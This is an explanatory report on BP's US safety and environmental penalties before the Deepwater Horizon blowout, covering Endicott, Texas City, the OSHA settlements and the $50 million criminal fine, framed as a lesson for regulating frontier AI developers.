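# BP's safety penalties before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and what they imply for penalties on AI developers

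## BP's American operations, their regulators and the penalties from 2000 to 2010

BP is an oil and gas company based in London. On 20 April 2010, a well it was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig and starting the largest accidental oil spill in US history. In the ten years before the blowout, US courts and agencies had repeatedly punished BP companies over waste dumped in Alaska, a refinery explosion that killed 15 people in Texas City, Texas, leaking pipelines, and a scheme to corner the propane market. Lustgarten (2012), in *A Punishment BP Can't Pay Off*, counted two felony convictions and a misdemeanor for environmental crimes in BP's record before the blowout.

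Graduated sanctions are penalties meant to grow more severe if a violator repeats or continues a violation, from warnings and fines up to loss of permission to operate. This escalation is supposed to make most violators stop early, so that authorities seldom need the harshest penalty. Anyone who would rely on graduated sanctions to restrain frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, has reason to ask why such sanctions did not stop BP, or whether BP's penalties ever formed a single escalating series.

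### Three businesses and their regulators

BP held its American businesses through subsidiaries, each a company in its own right, with its own name on permits, citations and criminal charges.

BP Products North America Inc. ran the refinery at Texas City. It was the third largest in the United States, with 1,200 permanent BP employees and hundreds of contractors, according to the *Fact Sheet on BP 2009 Monitoring Inspection* from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA enforces workplace safety law at refineries. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the Clean Air Act at them, including a section that Congress added in 1990 to prevent accidental releases that could kill people.

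BP Exploration (Alaska) Inc. produced oil on the North Slope, Alaska's Arctic coast. It was a wholly owned subsidiary of BP America and the sole operator of the Prudhoe Bay field, according to EPA's *BP North Slope Clean Water Act Settlement* (2011). More agencies regulated this business than either of the other two. EPA covered waste and spills, and the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) covered pipelines. The state regulators were the Department of Environmental Conservation and the Oil and Gas Conservation Commission, which oversaw wells.

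BP operated in the Gulf of Mexico through BP Exploration & Production Inc. Its regulator there was the US Minerals Management Service (MMS), which issued offshore leases and regulated drilling until 2010. MMS had no authority over refineries, and OSHA had no authority over the design of offshore wells. ProPublica (2010) reported that when the Deepwater Horizon sank, MMS was already looking into allegations that BP lacked proper documents for an emergency shutdown of another Gulf platform, the Atlantis.

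The Justice Department was the only authority involved in all the criminal cases. It prosecutes violations that the federal agencies investigate, and a judge then decides the sentence.

### What the penalties are

A civil penalty is a sum of money that an agency or a court can impose without a conviction. A criminal fine is part of a sentence, so it requires a guilty plea or verdict.

OSHA's gravest category of offence is the willful violation, which an employer commits with intentional disregard for the law or plain indifference to safety. Besides facing a penalty, the employer must correct the hazard by a set date, a duty called abatement, and failure to do so carries a further daily penalty. The employer can contest all of this. OSHA's *Citation and Notification of Penalty* gave BP 15 working days to object, and an objection takes the case to a separate tribunal, the Occupational Safety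 and Health Review Commission. Until the commission or a court affirms a contested citation, the penalty is only proposed. The company may therefore end up paying less than the figure OSHA announced, and paying it years later.

A court can put a convicted company on corporate probation, a period in which the company must meet conditions the court sets. If the company breaks them, the court can end the probation and sentence it again, which is called revocation. The government can also exclude a company from federal contracts and other federal dealings, either temporarily (suspension) or for longer (debarment).

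Personal safety means preventing common injuries to individual workers, such as falls and cuts, and companies usually measure it by injury rates. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and large releases from hazardous equipment, which are rare but can kill many people at once. A refinery can go for years with few falls and cuts while its relief valves decay, so a regulator can infer little about the risk of an explosion from a good injury rate.

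### The Endicott conviction

BP Exploration (Alaska) produced oil from under the Beaufort Sea at Endicott, a man-made gravel island northeast of Prudhoe Bay. It hired a contractor, Doyon Drilling Inc., to drill the wells. From 1993 to 1995 Doyon's employees got rid of waste by injecting it down the outer rim of the wells. The waste included paint thinner and toxic solvents containing lead and chemicals such as benzene, according to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration [Alaska] Pleads Guilty To Hazardous Substance Crime* (1999).

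BP's own crime was late reporting. The federal law on hazardous releases, known as Superfund or CERCLA, requires immediate notice to the authorities. BP's managers heard of the injections on 31 August 1995 and, by the company's account in Petroleum News, investigated before reporting them. In September 1999 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to one felony count. It also admitted giving Endicott too little oversight, auditing and funding. Prosecutors withheld further charges because BP had cooperated and had spent about $5 million on environmental management in Alaska during the investigation.

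On 1 February 2000, the federal court in Anchorage fined BP $500,000, the maximum, and put it on probation for five years. Doyon had already agreed to pay a $1 million fine and spend $2 million on compliance and training. Three Doyon employees were convicted of crimes, and one of them was sentenced to a year in jail. EPA listed four months of home confinement for the former rig supervisor.

The fine was a small part of the $22 million settlement, which also included a $6.5 million civil penalty for illegal disposal and for breaking drinking-water law. The civil complaint invoked four federal statutes (EPA 2013). Another $15 million was to pay for an environmental management system, the main condition of BP's probation. The system had to cover every BP facility in the United States and the Gulf of Mexico that explored for, drilled for or produced oil, according to the Justice Department's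 *BP Exploration [Alaska] Sentenced for Environmental Crime* (2000). A court-appointed monitor would oversee it. BP also agreed to change its performance bonuses to encourage staff to report environmental infractions.

This was an ambitious remedy on paper, because a crime on one gravel island had put BP's oil production across the country, including Gulf drilling, under a court's monitor. But the probation ended on 31 January 2005, according to BP's *Form 20-F* for 2004, its annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Texas City refinery exploded 51 days later, on 23 March. A longer probation would probably have made no difference there, because the management system did not cover refineries.

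It is harder to judge whether the system did much for drilling. BP reported that it had fully implemented the system in its Alaskan and mainland US production units during 2003 and had met the $15 million spending requirement, but these are measures of effort, not results. The system dealt with environmental management, and neither of the Justice Department's two announcements mentions well control or the inspection of equipment. Thirteen months after the probation ended, a corroded pipeline belonging to the same Alaskan subsidiary spilled more than 200,000 gallons of oil at Prudhoe Bay.

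### Penalties from 2001 to the blowout

The Alaskan penalties that followed Endicott were modest. In June 2002 the state's environmental department fined the subsidiary $300,000 over leak detection, according to *Violation Tracker Individual Record*, from Good Jobs First's database of corporate penalties. That August an explosion at a Prudhoe Bay well called A-22 severely injured a BP worker. Good Jobs First lists an OSHA fine of $6,300 at the well. The state's oil and gas commission proposed $2.53 million, the most it could charge, and then halved it, which still left a penalty about 200 times OSHA's. According to Nelson's *Commission reduces BP fine by half*, the commissioners were persuaded that BP had not acted in bad faith, and they credited it for the cost of a pilot project in remote monitoring.

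The early refining cases concerned air pollution. In 2001 three more BP companies, BP Exploration & Oil, Amoco Oil and Atlantic Richfield, settled with EPA and several states over sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides (*Consent Decree*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana). The air quality authority for the Los Angeles area sued BP for about $600 million over its refinery at Carson, California. In March 2005 BP settled without admitting liability. It agreed to pay $25 million in penalties and about $6 million in past emissions fees, and promised a further $50 million for community programmes and cleaner equipment.

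BP's penalties grew after the Texas City explosion. In September 2005 OSHA fined the company more than $21 million, the agency's largest penalty up to then, and BP signed an agreement to correct the hazards. On 25 October 2007 the Justice Department announced three settlements worth about $373 million in total. BP Products North America agreed to plead guilty to a felony over the explosion and pay $50 million. BP Exploration (Alaska) agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanor over the pipeline spills and pay $20 million. The third settlement, about $303 million, concerned propane trading.

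The propane case had nothing to do with safety, which makes it a useful comparison. In February 2004 traders at a BP America subsidiary bought more propane than the whole available supply in a pipeline system that runs from the Gulf Coast to the Northeast, and then sold some of it to other companies at an inflated price. The Justice Department's *British Petroleum to Pay More Than $370 Million in Environmental Crimes, Fraud* (2007) put the loss to those companies at more than $53 million. BP America signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge and then hold it back, here for three years, as long as the company keeps to the terms. It agreed to:

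- a criminal penalty of $100 million
- a civil penalty of $125 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which polices such markets
- $25 million to a consumer fraud fund
- about $53 million in restitution

Prosecutors also obtained an indictment of four former employees.

So about four-fifths of the money announced that day was for a fraud that injured nobody. That share somewhat overstates the contrast, because restitution only returns what the victims lost, and the Texas City plea also required repairs that the Justice Department's *Prosecution of Environmental Crimes by the Environment and Natural Resources Division* (2007) estimated at $265 million. Even without the restitution, BP America paid $250 million for the fraud, nearly five times the estimated loss.

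Two large cases were still open when the well blew out. In March 2009 the government had sued BP's Alaskan subsidiary over the pipeline spills, and PHMSA's *Enforcement Action Details* show no resolution until 2011. In October 2009 OSHA had proposed another $87.43 million in penalties at Texas City, partly for new willful violations but mostly for failure to abate hazards covered by the 2005 agreement. OSHA's *Stipulation and Agreement* (2010) settled the failure-to-abate part in August 2010, nearly four months after the blowout.

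The table lists the main sanctions up to that day. It leaves out OSHA's citations at BP's other refineries and many minor sanctions (BP reported about $4 million in other US fines and penalties for 2004 and early 2005 alone).

| Date | Event | BP company | Authority and law | Amount | Position on 20 April 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1999 | Endicott waste dumping | BP Exploration (Alaska) | EPA and Justice Department; waste and drinking-water laws | $6.5 million civil | Paid by February 2000 |
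| 1 February 2000 | Late report of the dumping | BP Exploration (Alaska) | Federal court, Anchorage; Superfund law | $500,000 criminal | Paid; probation over |
| 2001 | Refinery emissions | BP Exploration & Oil, Amoco Oil, Atlantic Richfield | EPA and states; Clean Air Act | Emission controls; no sum in BP's annual report | Settled |
| June 2002 | Leak-detection violation | BP Exploration (Alaska) | Alaska environmental department | $300,000 civil | Imposed; payment unconfirmed |
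| August 2002 | Well A-22 explosion | BP Exploration (Alaska) | OSHA; workplace safety law | $6,300 civil | Imposed; payment unconfirmed |
| After August 2002 | Well A-22 explosion | BP Exploration (Alaska) | Alaska oil and gas commission | About $1.27 million civil | Imposed; payment unconfirmed |
| March 2005 | Carson refinery emissions | BP West Coast Products | Los Angeles-area air authority | $25 million civil, plus about $6 million in fees | Settled |
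| September 2005 | Texas City explosion | BP Products North America | OSHA; workplace safety law | Over $21 million civil | Settled |
| October 2007 | Texas City explosion | BP Products North America | Justice Department and federal court, Houston; Clean Air Act | $50 million criminal | Paid; on probation |
| October 2007 | Propane manipulation | BP America | Justice Department and futures commission; commodity and fraud laws | About $303 million in all | Settled; prosecution deferred |
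| November 2007 | Prudhoe Bay spills | BP Exploration (Alaska) | Justice Department and federal court, Alaska; Clean Water Act | $20 million criminal | Paid; on probation |
| March 2009 | Prudhoe Bay spills | BP Exploration (Alaska) | Justice Department for EPA and PHMSA; water, air and pipeline laws | None yet ($25 million civil in 2011) | Lawsuit pending |
| October 2009 | Texas City hazards | BP Products North America | OSHA; workplace safety law | $87.43 million proposed | Contested and unpaid |

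Criminal fines rose from $500,000 to $50 million in under a decade, but not through a working system of graduated sanctions. Different authorities set the penalties in the table, under different laws and against different subsidiaries, for offenses that ranged from a late report in Alaska to a refinery explosion in Texas. BP Exploration (Alaska) was convicted twice, and the second conviction cost it far more than the first, although the second charge was a misdemeanor and the first a felony. The clearest case of one authority raising its demands on one subsidiary at one site is OSHA at Texas City, and BP was still disputing the second, larger demand when the well blew out. No penalty in the table came from MMS or fell on the company that was drilling in the Gulf.

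BP's first large penalty for endangering workers came after an explosion had killed 15 of them. The Carson settlement, reached in the same month as the explosion, was slightly larger but concerned air pollution. Before then, the largest penalty in the table for physically endangering workers was the state penalty for well A-22, which was halved to about $1.27 million.

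## The workplace-safety fines at the Texas City refinery

### The explosion of 23 March 2005

The explosion started in the refinery's isomerization unit, which raised the octane of an ingredient of gasoline. The unit included the raffinate splitter, a 164-foot tower that separated partly refined gasoline into a heavier liquid and a lighter vapour. BP had shut the unit for maintenance during the previous month, and on 23 March operators restarted the splitter. A restart was the most dangerous phase of the unit's operation, because it brought flammable hydrocarbons back into equipment at high temperature and pressure. The federal judge who later accepted BP's guilty plea, Rosenthal (2009), in *United States v. BP Products North America Inc*, set out what went wrong, mostly from BP's own admissions:

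1. Operators filled the bottom of the tower higher than BP's written procedures allowed, as they commonly did at startups.
2. They fed liquid in while no product was leaving the tower. An instrument showed the level falling when it was in fact rising. Staff had skipped the required instrument checks, though BP knew that the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, might not be working.
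3. Alarms failed, or workers ignored them. About two days earlier, maintenance staff had warned that nobody had properly inspected the unit's critical alarms, and BP let the restart go ahead anyway.
4. As pressure built up, liquid and vapour escaped from the tower into a blowdown stack, which cooled some of the vapour and vented the rest into the open air. BP's procedures called for a flare, which would have burned the vapour off. BP had not studied since at least 1999 whether the stack was big enough, and an inspection in April 2003 had found that its cooling system did not work.
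5. Liquid overflowed the top of the stack and ran to the ground, and a cloud of vapour formed. Shortly after 1:15 p.m. the cloud exploded, probably because the engine of a truck parked nearby ignited it.

The blast killed 15 people in two temporary office trailers about 150 feet from the stack and injured at least 170 other workers. The dead were contractors with no part in running the unit, and BP had not told the people in the trailers about the restart. Rena Steinzor, a retired law professor, wrote in *bp rides and fails again* (2024) that the liquid reached about 155 feet in a tower that operators were never supposed to fill past nine feet, and that the operators had worked 29 or more 12-hour shifts in a row. Her article appeared on the website of Jordan Barab, who helped run OSHA when it fined BP in 2009.

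### What BP agreed to in September 2005

OSHA and BP Products signed a settlement on 22 September 2005. BP agreed to pay $21,361,500 and gave up its right to contest the citations, but expressly denied OSHA's allegations.

Most of the items OSHA had cited needed little further work. The longest citation had 301 items. According to the OSHA settlement, BP resolved 108 by shutting the isomerization unit, seven by retiring the unit's blowdown stack, and 173 by moving contractor trailers and the electrical equipment connected to them, which left 13. So the citations dealt mainly with the place where people had already died, and any wider change at the refinery depended on the settlement's other main term, an outside audit.

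The settlement required BP to hire a firm acceptable to OSHA to examine how the whole refinery managed process safety. The audit had to cover eleven topics, including the location of workers near hazardous equipment, alarms, startup procedures, automatic safety systems and "the adequacy of pressure relief for individual pieces of equipment". The auditor would report within six months, send two progress reports and finish after two years. BP then had to carry out "all feasible recommendations" and explain in writing why it declined any others.

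The settlement gave BP no deadline for carrying out a recommendation. OSHA later treated 22 September 2009 as the deadline, but that date came from a clause under which the settlement expired after four years, or sooner if BP certified that it had finished. Under another clause, the audit provisions counted as satisfied once BP told OSHA that the experts had completed their work. Read literally, that clause would have let BP meet its obligation before repairing anything the experts found.

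BP told the court that complying with the settlement would cost $15 million, less than the fine. It eventually spent far more on the refinery, and the estimate suggests that neither side had yet worked out how much repair the audit would lead to.

### The audit and its critic

AcuTech, a consulting firm, carried out the audit in 2006 with a team of seven engineers, some of them from a second firm. It identified 26 processes covered by OSHA's process safety standard. BP was permanently closing two of them, so the auditors reviewed the other 24. The standard has 14 elements, such as hazard analysis, training and equipment maintenance. AcuTech tested three of these elements in every process and each of the rest in a sample of at least five processes.

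Michael Sawyer, a safety consultant whom many plaintiffs had hired for their civil suits, called this a "spot check". By his count, the auditors had tested mechanical integrity (the soundness of equipment such as pipes, vessels and relief valves) in only 38% of the units, hazard analyses in 31% and employee training in 54%. Sawyer argued that BP had broken the settlement, which required a "comprehensive" audit. The victims submitted his report to Rosenthal, who was deciding whether to accept BP's plea, because the proposed probation required BP to comply with the settlement.

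Rosenthal rejected the criticism. OSHA's own guidance endorsed sampling in such audits if the sample was large enough to give some confidence in the result, and an industry body's guidelines described a sample of 10–20% as adequate in most cases. AcuTech had also considered the risk of each process, recent changes to it and recent incidents when choosing what to test. Inspecting every piece of equipment would have taken years, and AcuTech had six months. Rosenthal also gave weight to OSHA's view that BP had met the audit requirement, because courts usually defer to an agency on technical matters within its remit.

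Rosenthal was probably right about sampling, since an auditor can learn a good deal about whether a refinery keeps up its inspection records from nine units out of 24. Sawyer had a stronger case about what the audit had left out. AcuTech acknowledged that its first audit had not analysed the eleven listed matters in detail. In 2007 OSHA's area office issued subpoenas, interviewed people about the audit and concluded that BP had not fully complied on pressure relief. After the government warned BP that non-compliance would endanger its plea agreement, BP promised in January 2008 to have an outside expert test the engineering of its relief systems, concentrating on two units. Rosenthal accepted that Sawyer appeared to be correct about the gap, but saw the episode as a sign of OSHA's diligence, because OSHA had found the gap and made BP act.

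Sawyer also objected that AcuTech had verified BP's compliance first-hand only once, in the initial audit. Its later progress reports relied entirely on what BP told it, and BP could list an item as "closed" when it had only scheduled the work. Rosenthal found that the settlement allowed both practices, which seems a fair reading of a loosely drafted document. But this meant that AcuTech went more than three years without checking whether BP had fixed the problems found in the audit.

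### Four more deaths

Four workers died in separate accidents at the refinery between the settlement and the end of 2008. OSHA lists three deaths of contractors' employees. In July 2006 a scissor lift crushed a man against a pipe rack, in June 2007 a man was electrocuted while working on a lighting circuit, and in October 2008 a front-end loader struck a man and pinned him against a guard rail. These were failures of personal safety. Rosenthal found them unrelated to the kind of conduct that led to the 2005 explosion, and noted that BP had apparently not been implicated.

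The other death resulted from a process-safety failure. On 14 January 2008, during a startup, excess pressure blew a 500-pound lid off a water-filtration vessel with defective bolts, killing William Gracia, a BP employee. Only months earlier, OSHA had told BP that its audit of pressure relief was inadequate. BP settled by agreeing to correct six violations and pay $28,000.

OSHA's penalties depend on how many violations it cites and how it classifies them. It cited BP for serious violations after Gracia's death, and these carry a much lower maximum penalty than willful ones. The following year, it fined BP $210,000 for each uncorrected item at the same refinery, seven and a half times what BP paid over his death.

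### From "no evidence" to 270 failures

In 2008 OSHA told the court that, on the information it then had, it had "not found any evidence" that BP was violating the settlement. Rosenthal described this as a certification that BP was in compliance, a stronger claim than OSHA had made. In October 2009 OSHA issued 270 notifications of failure to abate under the same settlement, along with citations for 439 new willful violations.

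Timing partly explains the reversal. OSHA can penalise a failure to abate only after the deadline for correction has passed, which by OSHA's reading happened on 22 September 2009. OSHA had warned BP in August that it would treat anything still uncorrected on 23 September as a breach, according to Claims Journal's *OSHA Says BP Texas Refinery Has Failed to Improve Safety Since Blast* (2009).

But the same letter listed work that was already overdue in March, including 138 checks of pipe thickness on a unit that provided more than half of the refinery's capacity. OSHA alleged the 439 new violations under its ordinary process safety standard, which had applied throughout, so they did not depend on the deadline.

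OSHA had also not checked BP's compliance thoroughly before 2009. It counted 17 inspections at the refinery in four years in its *BP History Fact Sheet*, and its staff met BP's managers every month. But its comprehensive inspection of BP's compliance began only on 4 May 2009 and took six months. OSHA's 2008 statement is therefore weak evidence that BP was complying at the time.

Dean McDaniel, OSHA's regional administrator, blamed BP, saying the company had taken many steps in the first three years "but later their commitment waned", according to Claims Journal. The overdue pipe checks are consistent with his account. BP says it spent more than $1 billion on safety and infrastructure at the refinery from 2005 to 2009, but that total does not show whether its effort declined towards the end.

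BP and OSHA also disagreed about what BP had to finish by 2009. Of the 270 notifications, 28 concerned pressure relief. The other 242 concerned safety instrumented systems, which detect dangerous conditions and shut a process down automatically, and the analysis needed to decide where to install them. AcuTech had recommended in 2006 that BP adopt an industry standard for such systems. By February 2008, according to AcuTech's final report, BP planned to finish the work at the end of 2012, more than three years after the settlement expired. Sawyer told the court that this was too slow. Rosenthal answered that Sawyer had given no reason to reject OSHA's judgement that the timetable was reasonable.

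So OSHA had good reason to know, at least eighteen months ahead, that BP would not have these systems in place by September 2009. If OSHA considered that date binding, it could have objected in early 2008, when BP still had time to speed up. This is the strongest point in BP's favour. It also supports Sawyer, because nearly all the notifications concerned the subjects on which the court had found his criticism insufficient.

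So the notifications came when they did because the deadline had passed. The amount of work still undone seems to have more to do with the settlement, which set no interim dates, and with OSHA, which for years relied heavily on BP's own account of its progress.

### How OSHA reached $87.43 million

OSHA could charge up to $7,000 a day for each uncorrected item and up to $70,000 for each willful violation. It used both maximums and counted 30 days for each uncorrected item, according to its parent agency, the US Department of Labor.

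| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to abate, as announced | 270 × $7,000 × 30 days | $56.70 million |
| New willful violations | 439 × $70,000 | $30.73 million |
| Total announced | | $87.43 million |
| Duplicates removed | 29 × $7,000 × 30 days | −$6.09 million |
| Failure to abate, corrected | 241 × $7,000 × 30 days | $50.61 million |
| Corrected total | $50.61 million + $30.73 million | $81.34 million |

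The duplicates were a clerical error. Government lawyers found in November 2009 that OSHA had listed 29 items twice, and they moved at once to amend the notifications.

The size of the penalty depended mostly on how OSHA counted. All 270 notifications arose from two provisions of the 2005 settlement. One notification per provision, at the same daily rate over the same 30 days, would have produced a penalty of $420,000. OSHA instead counted each instance separately, and its area director chose the highest penalty available because BP knew the hazards, the rules and the history of the site so well. The law gave OSHA a great deal of discretion, but the agency did not use it fully until four years after the explosion. It used far less of that discretion in most refinery cases. Barab put the average penalty in OSHA's national refinery inspection programme at about $160,000, in testimony printed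 in the US Senate's *Production Over Protections* (2012).

### BP's defence

BP contested the 2009 penalties, arguing that it had honoured the 2005 settlement and that the citations ignored its progress. It said it had completed about 660 required actions and recommendations before the settlement expired (BP 2012). On 21 September 2009, one day before the deadline, it petitioned OSHA to clarify what five actions required and when they were due. These actions concerned the installation of safety control systems and pressure loss in the pipes leading to relief valves. OSHA denied an amended version of the petition on 15 October and issued the 270 notifications two weeks later.

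The five disputed actions and the 270 failures probably refer to much the same unfinished work. A single action, such as installing automatic shutdown systems, could cover many separate places where OSHA found a system missing or an analysis incomplete.

BP made real progress, cutting the number of blowdown stacks in service from twelve to one by early 2008, with the remaining one handling low-risk material. The US Department of Labor's *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation* acknowledged that BP had made many safety-related changes. But the count of 660 actions is a weak defence because it gives every action the same weight. The few in dispute concerned relief valves and automatic shutdown, which are among the last protections when a vessel overfills or its pressure gets too high. The isomerization unit had no safety instrumented system when it exploded.

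### The settlements of 2010 and 2012

On 12 August 2010 BP agreed to pay the full $50.61 million in fines for failure to abate, but still denied breaking the 2005 settlement. Its spokesman told the trade magazine ENR that the citations did "not reflect the progress made at Texas City since 2005". Barab told ENR that the new agreement, unlike the 2005 settlement, had a strictly laid-out plan.

The new terms support his view. BP had to set aside $500 million for the work, compared with the $15 million it had once estimated for complying with the earlier settlement. It had to report its progress against fixed schedules every quarter, and meeting those schedules would count significantly toward the refinery manager's pay and bonus. Independent experts had to verify that BP had done the work it reported, whereas AcuTech had only passed on BP's reports.

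Like AcuTech, these experts would mostly sample, checking 10% of the items in most categories. But they had to review every case in the most hazardous category, where BP needed to make an accident roughly a thousand times less likely or reduce its consequences comparably. When BP found such a hazard, it had 72 hours to begin temporary protections. If it could not reduce the risk enough within 90 days, it had to shut the process down or propose an alternative that OSHA did not object to. This requirement came closer to withdrawing permission to operate than anything in the 2005 settlement.

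In return, OSHA limited how it could penalize BP for missing some repair deadlines. Many repairs had to wait for planned shutdowns of the refinery's units, so their deadlines fell after the agreement ended in March 2012, as OSHA's *BP Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet* explains. If BP missed those deadlines for correcting relief valves or installing shutdown systems, OSHA could cite it for breaking the process safety standard but could not issue another notification of failure to abate, which carries a daily penalty.

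BP did not settle most of the 439 willful citations until July 2012, when it paid $13,027,000 to resolve 409 of them. OSHA had proposed $28.63 million for those 409. According to the US Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations*, OSHA withdrew 110 citations after BP produced new documents showing that some of the equipment was not covered by the standard, was out of service at the time of the inspection, or already followed good engineering practice. BP accepted 57 citations as willful and 31 as serious, a lesser category. OSHA combined most of the rest into fewer citations that it no longer classed as willful.

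So about a quarter of the willful citations were dropped after a check of the documents. That gives some support to BP's complaint about the inspection, but it also means BP had not produced the right records before OSHA issued the citations.

The remaining 30 citations, which stayed in dispute, concerned relief valves. These valves open when the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit and close when the pressure at the valve has fallen far enough. The review commission, OSHRC, explained in a decision on the same question that friction in the pipe between vessel and valve lowers the pressure that reaches the valve. If the loss is too large, a valve can close while the vessel still needs relief. OSHA maintained that a loss above 3% of the set pressure violated its standard, while BP maintained that a loss of up to 5% was acceptable.

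BP paid a total of about $63.6 million, or 78%, of the $81.34 million in the corrected 2009 proposal. But OSHA could not make BP correct a newly cited hazard while BP was contesting the citation, unless the danger was imminent. Barab told the Senate subcommittee that such contests could last for years while workers kept working amid the disputed hazards. In July 2012, nearly seven years after the first settlement, OSHA determined that BP had corrected all the failures to abate.

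### The Ohio refinery, and whether BP fixed only what OSHA cited

BP's refinery in Oregon, Ohio, near Toledo, is a useful test because its managers had the Texas City explosion as a warning. OSHA inspected the refinery after the explosion and fined BP $2.4 million in April 2006. Most of the fine was for 32 willful citations, for violations that OSHA considered similar to those in Texas. OSHA's head, Edwin Foulke, said BP had "failed to learn from the lessons of Texas City" (CNN Money, *BP fined $2.4M for refinery safety problems*, 2006). The fine came barely a year after the explosion, so the violations may show only that BP was slow to pass the lessons on to its other refineries.

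BP settled the Ohio case in 2007, and OSHA returned in September 2009 to check compliance. It found that BP had complied with the settlement, but it also found many violations that the settlement had not covered. On 8 March 2010, six weeks before the Gulf blowout, OSHA proposed another $3,042,000 in fines. The US Department of Labor's *US Labor Department's OSHA proposes more than $3 million in fines* lists 26 instances of deficient pressure relief and nine buildings whose occupants could be hurt or killed if a fire damaged them. Pressure relief and the location of occupied buildings had both been central to the Texas City disaster.

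Barab told the Senate subcommittee that BP had fixed the specific violations from the first Ohio inspection, but that OSHA "found the exact same problems in other units in the plant".

There are reasons not to make too much of this. OSHA usually inspects only one to three units of a refinery, so a second inspection can find old problems in units the first didn't cover. BP was also not unusual. Across the refineries in OSHA's national programme, more than 70% of the violations fell under the same four requirements of the process safety standard, and inspectors kept finding the same violations at different refineries, including refineries with the same owner.

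At Texas City, BP also fixed hazards outside the unit that exploded. It emptied or removed every trailer within 500 feet of a blowdown stack or flare, and it took blowdown stacks out of service across the site. These hazards were easy to see and closely tied to the deaths, and BP could deal with many of them by moving or demolishing something. It was much slower to fix relief valves and shutdown systems, which engineers first had to check unit by unit to find the problems.

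The evidence therefore suggests that a citation was a poor way to make BP look for the same fault elsewhere. In Ohio, BP complied fully with its settlement but still had 26 instances of deficient pressure relief. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that BP fixed only what OSHA cited.

A fire at the Ohio refinery killed two brothers working the night shift in September 2022. Liquid naphtha, a highly flammable petroleum product, had overflowed from a tower into a drum that normally held vapour, and the brothers released it to the ground, believing it was mostly water. Workers had coped with a similar overflow in 2019, according to Steinzor's article on Barab's website, but BP had done nothing to prevent another. OSHA issued ten serious citations and proposed a fine of $156,250, which it later reduced to $135,000.

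## How the $50 million criminal fine was calculated

On 24 October 2007, BP Products signed an agreement to plead guilty to one felony over the Texas City explosion, pay a $50 million fine and serve three years of probation. The two sides used a federal rule that lets a judge accept or reject an agreed sentence but not change it. Victims of the explosion wanted the judge to reject the agreement, largely because they thought the fine was too low. Judge Rosenthal heard their objections for more than a year before she accepted the plea on 12 March 2009. She explained in her opinion how prosecutors had arrived at $50 million and why they doubted that a trial would lead to a larger fine.

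### Why prosecutors used the Clean Air Act

Two very similar sets of federal rules, OSHA's process safety standard and EPA's Risk Management Plan rules, covered the refinery's hazardous equipment. EPA issued its rules under the Clean Air Act's accident-prevention section, which was a response to the chemical disaster at Bhopal, India.

OSHA's standard and EPA's rules carry very different criminal penalties. Breaking OSHA's standard is not a felony. Even if a willful violation kills an employee, a first offence carries at most six months in jail and a default maximum fine of $10,000. A knowing violation of EPA's rules is a felony, and the default maximum fine for a company is $500,000 per count.

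So prosecutors charged BP over the deaths of 15 workers under an air-pollution law. The single count alleged that BP had no proper written procedures for keeping its equipment sound and had not warned contractors of the danger of occupying trailers near the isomerization unit. The Justice Department described the case as the first prosecution under the law's accident-prevention section. BP would also have been the first company convicted of breaking the accident-prevention rules, but Hershey Creamery was convicted while Rosenthal was still considering BP's plea. Hershey Creamery admitted storing and using ammonia improperly, in a case with no deaths, and agreed to pay $100,000.

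### The Alternative Fines Act

The agreed fine was a hundred times the default maximum of $500,000. The Alternative Fines Act allows a fine of up to twice the money anyone gained from the offence, or twice the money that people other than the offender lost, whichever is greater. A court may not use this higher limit if doing so would "unduly complicate or prolong the sentencing process", in which case the default maximum applies. Congress did not define that phrase, but a House committee gave the example in 1984 that a judge could decline to work out the gain if doing so needed a hearing longer than the trial.

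Few courts had interpreted the Act, and the victims disagreed with BP and the prosecutors about nearly all of it.

The victims and prosecutors disagreed first about what counted as a loss. The victims wanted to include pain, grief and the loss of a spouse's companionship. They argued that the Act applied only if there was some financial loss, but that every kind of loss then counted toward the total. Prosecutors replied that a crime causing $1 of financial loss and $50 million of suffering would then allow a fine of more than $100 million, while a crime causing only the suffering would not come under the Act at all. Rosenthal held that only financial losses counted. Her reading fits the wording of the Act, though it leaves out much of what the families had lost.

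Causation was a harder question. BP and the prosecutors argued that the Act covers only gains and losses that the offence proximately caused, meaning closely and foreseeably enough to hold the offender legally responsible. The victims said it was enough that the explosion would not have happened without the offence. BP conceded that much, but pointed to many other causes that were not crimes, such as poor communication, thin staffing and excessive overtime. A BP manager had since agreed, in testimony at a civil trial, that the company was guilty of a felony that caused the accident. The victims said this left no risk of losing on causation. Rosenthal thought the testimony met only the victims' looser test, and she found more support in earlier cases for the stricter one.

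The last dispute was about how the gain or loss had to be proved. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the Supreme Court had ruled that a jury must find, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact that raises the maximum punishment for a crime, apart from a previous conviction. BP argued that this rule applied to fines. If it did, prosecutors would have to prove the gain or loss to a jury by that standard, rather than to a judge on the balance of the evidence. Rosenthal saw good arguments against BP's view but thought it might prevail. It did three years later, when the Supreme Court extended the rule to criminal fines by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Southern Union Company v. United States*.

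### The calculation

Prosecutors based the fine on BP's gain. They estimated how much BP had saved before the explosion by not replacing blowdown stacks and not housing contractors away from the refinery, both of which it did afterwards.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| BP's cost of replacing eleven other blowdown stacks | $50 million |
| BP's cost of an offsite facility for contractors | $33 million |
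| Share of both costs assigned to the isomerization unit | About $25 million |
| Share doubled under the Alternative Fines Act | $50 million |

The eleven stacks also cost $50 million, but this is a coincidence. Rosenthal did not record how prosecutors divided the costs, and the division is hard to reconstruct. An equal share of the stacks comes to about $4.5 million. The isomerization unit would then have to account for about $20 million of the $33 million contractor facility to reach $25 million, although the refinery had 29 refining units. Either prosecutors believed that the isomerization unit's stack would have cost far more than the others, or they assigned that unit a very large share of the facility.

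The prosecutors' remarks suggest that their estimate was high. One told Rosenthal that they had "stretched the facts as far as we think we can stretch them". No law had required BP to replace the stack or move the contractors, and the government called the work a "voluntary remedial measure". BP maintained that, without its agreement, nobody could have proved even the $25 million.

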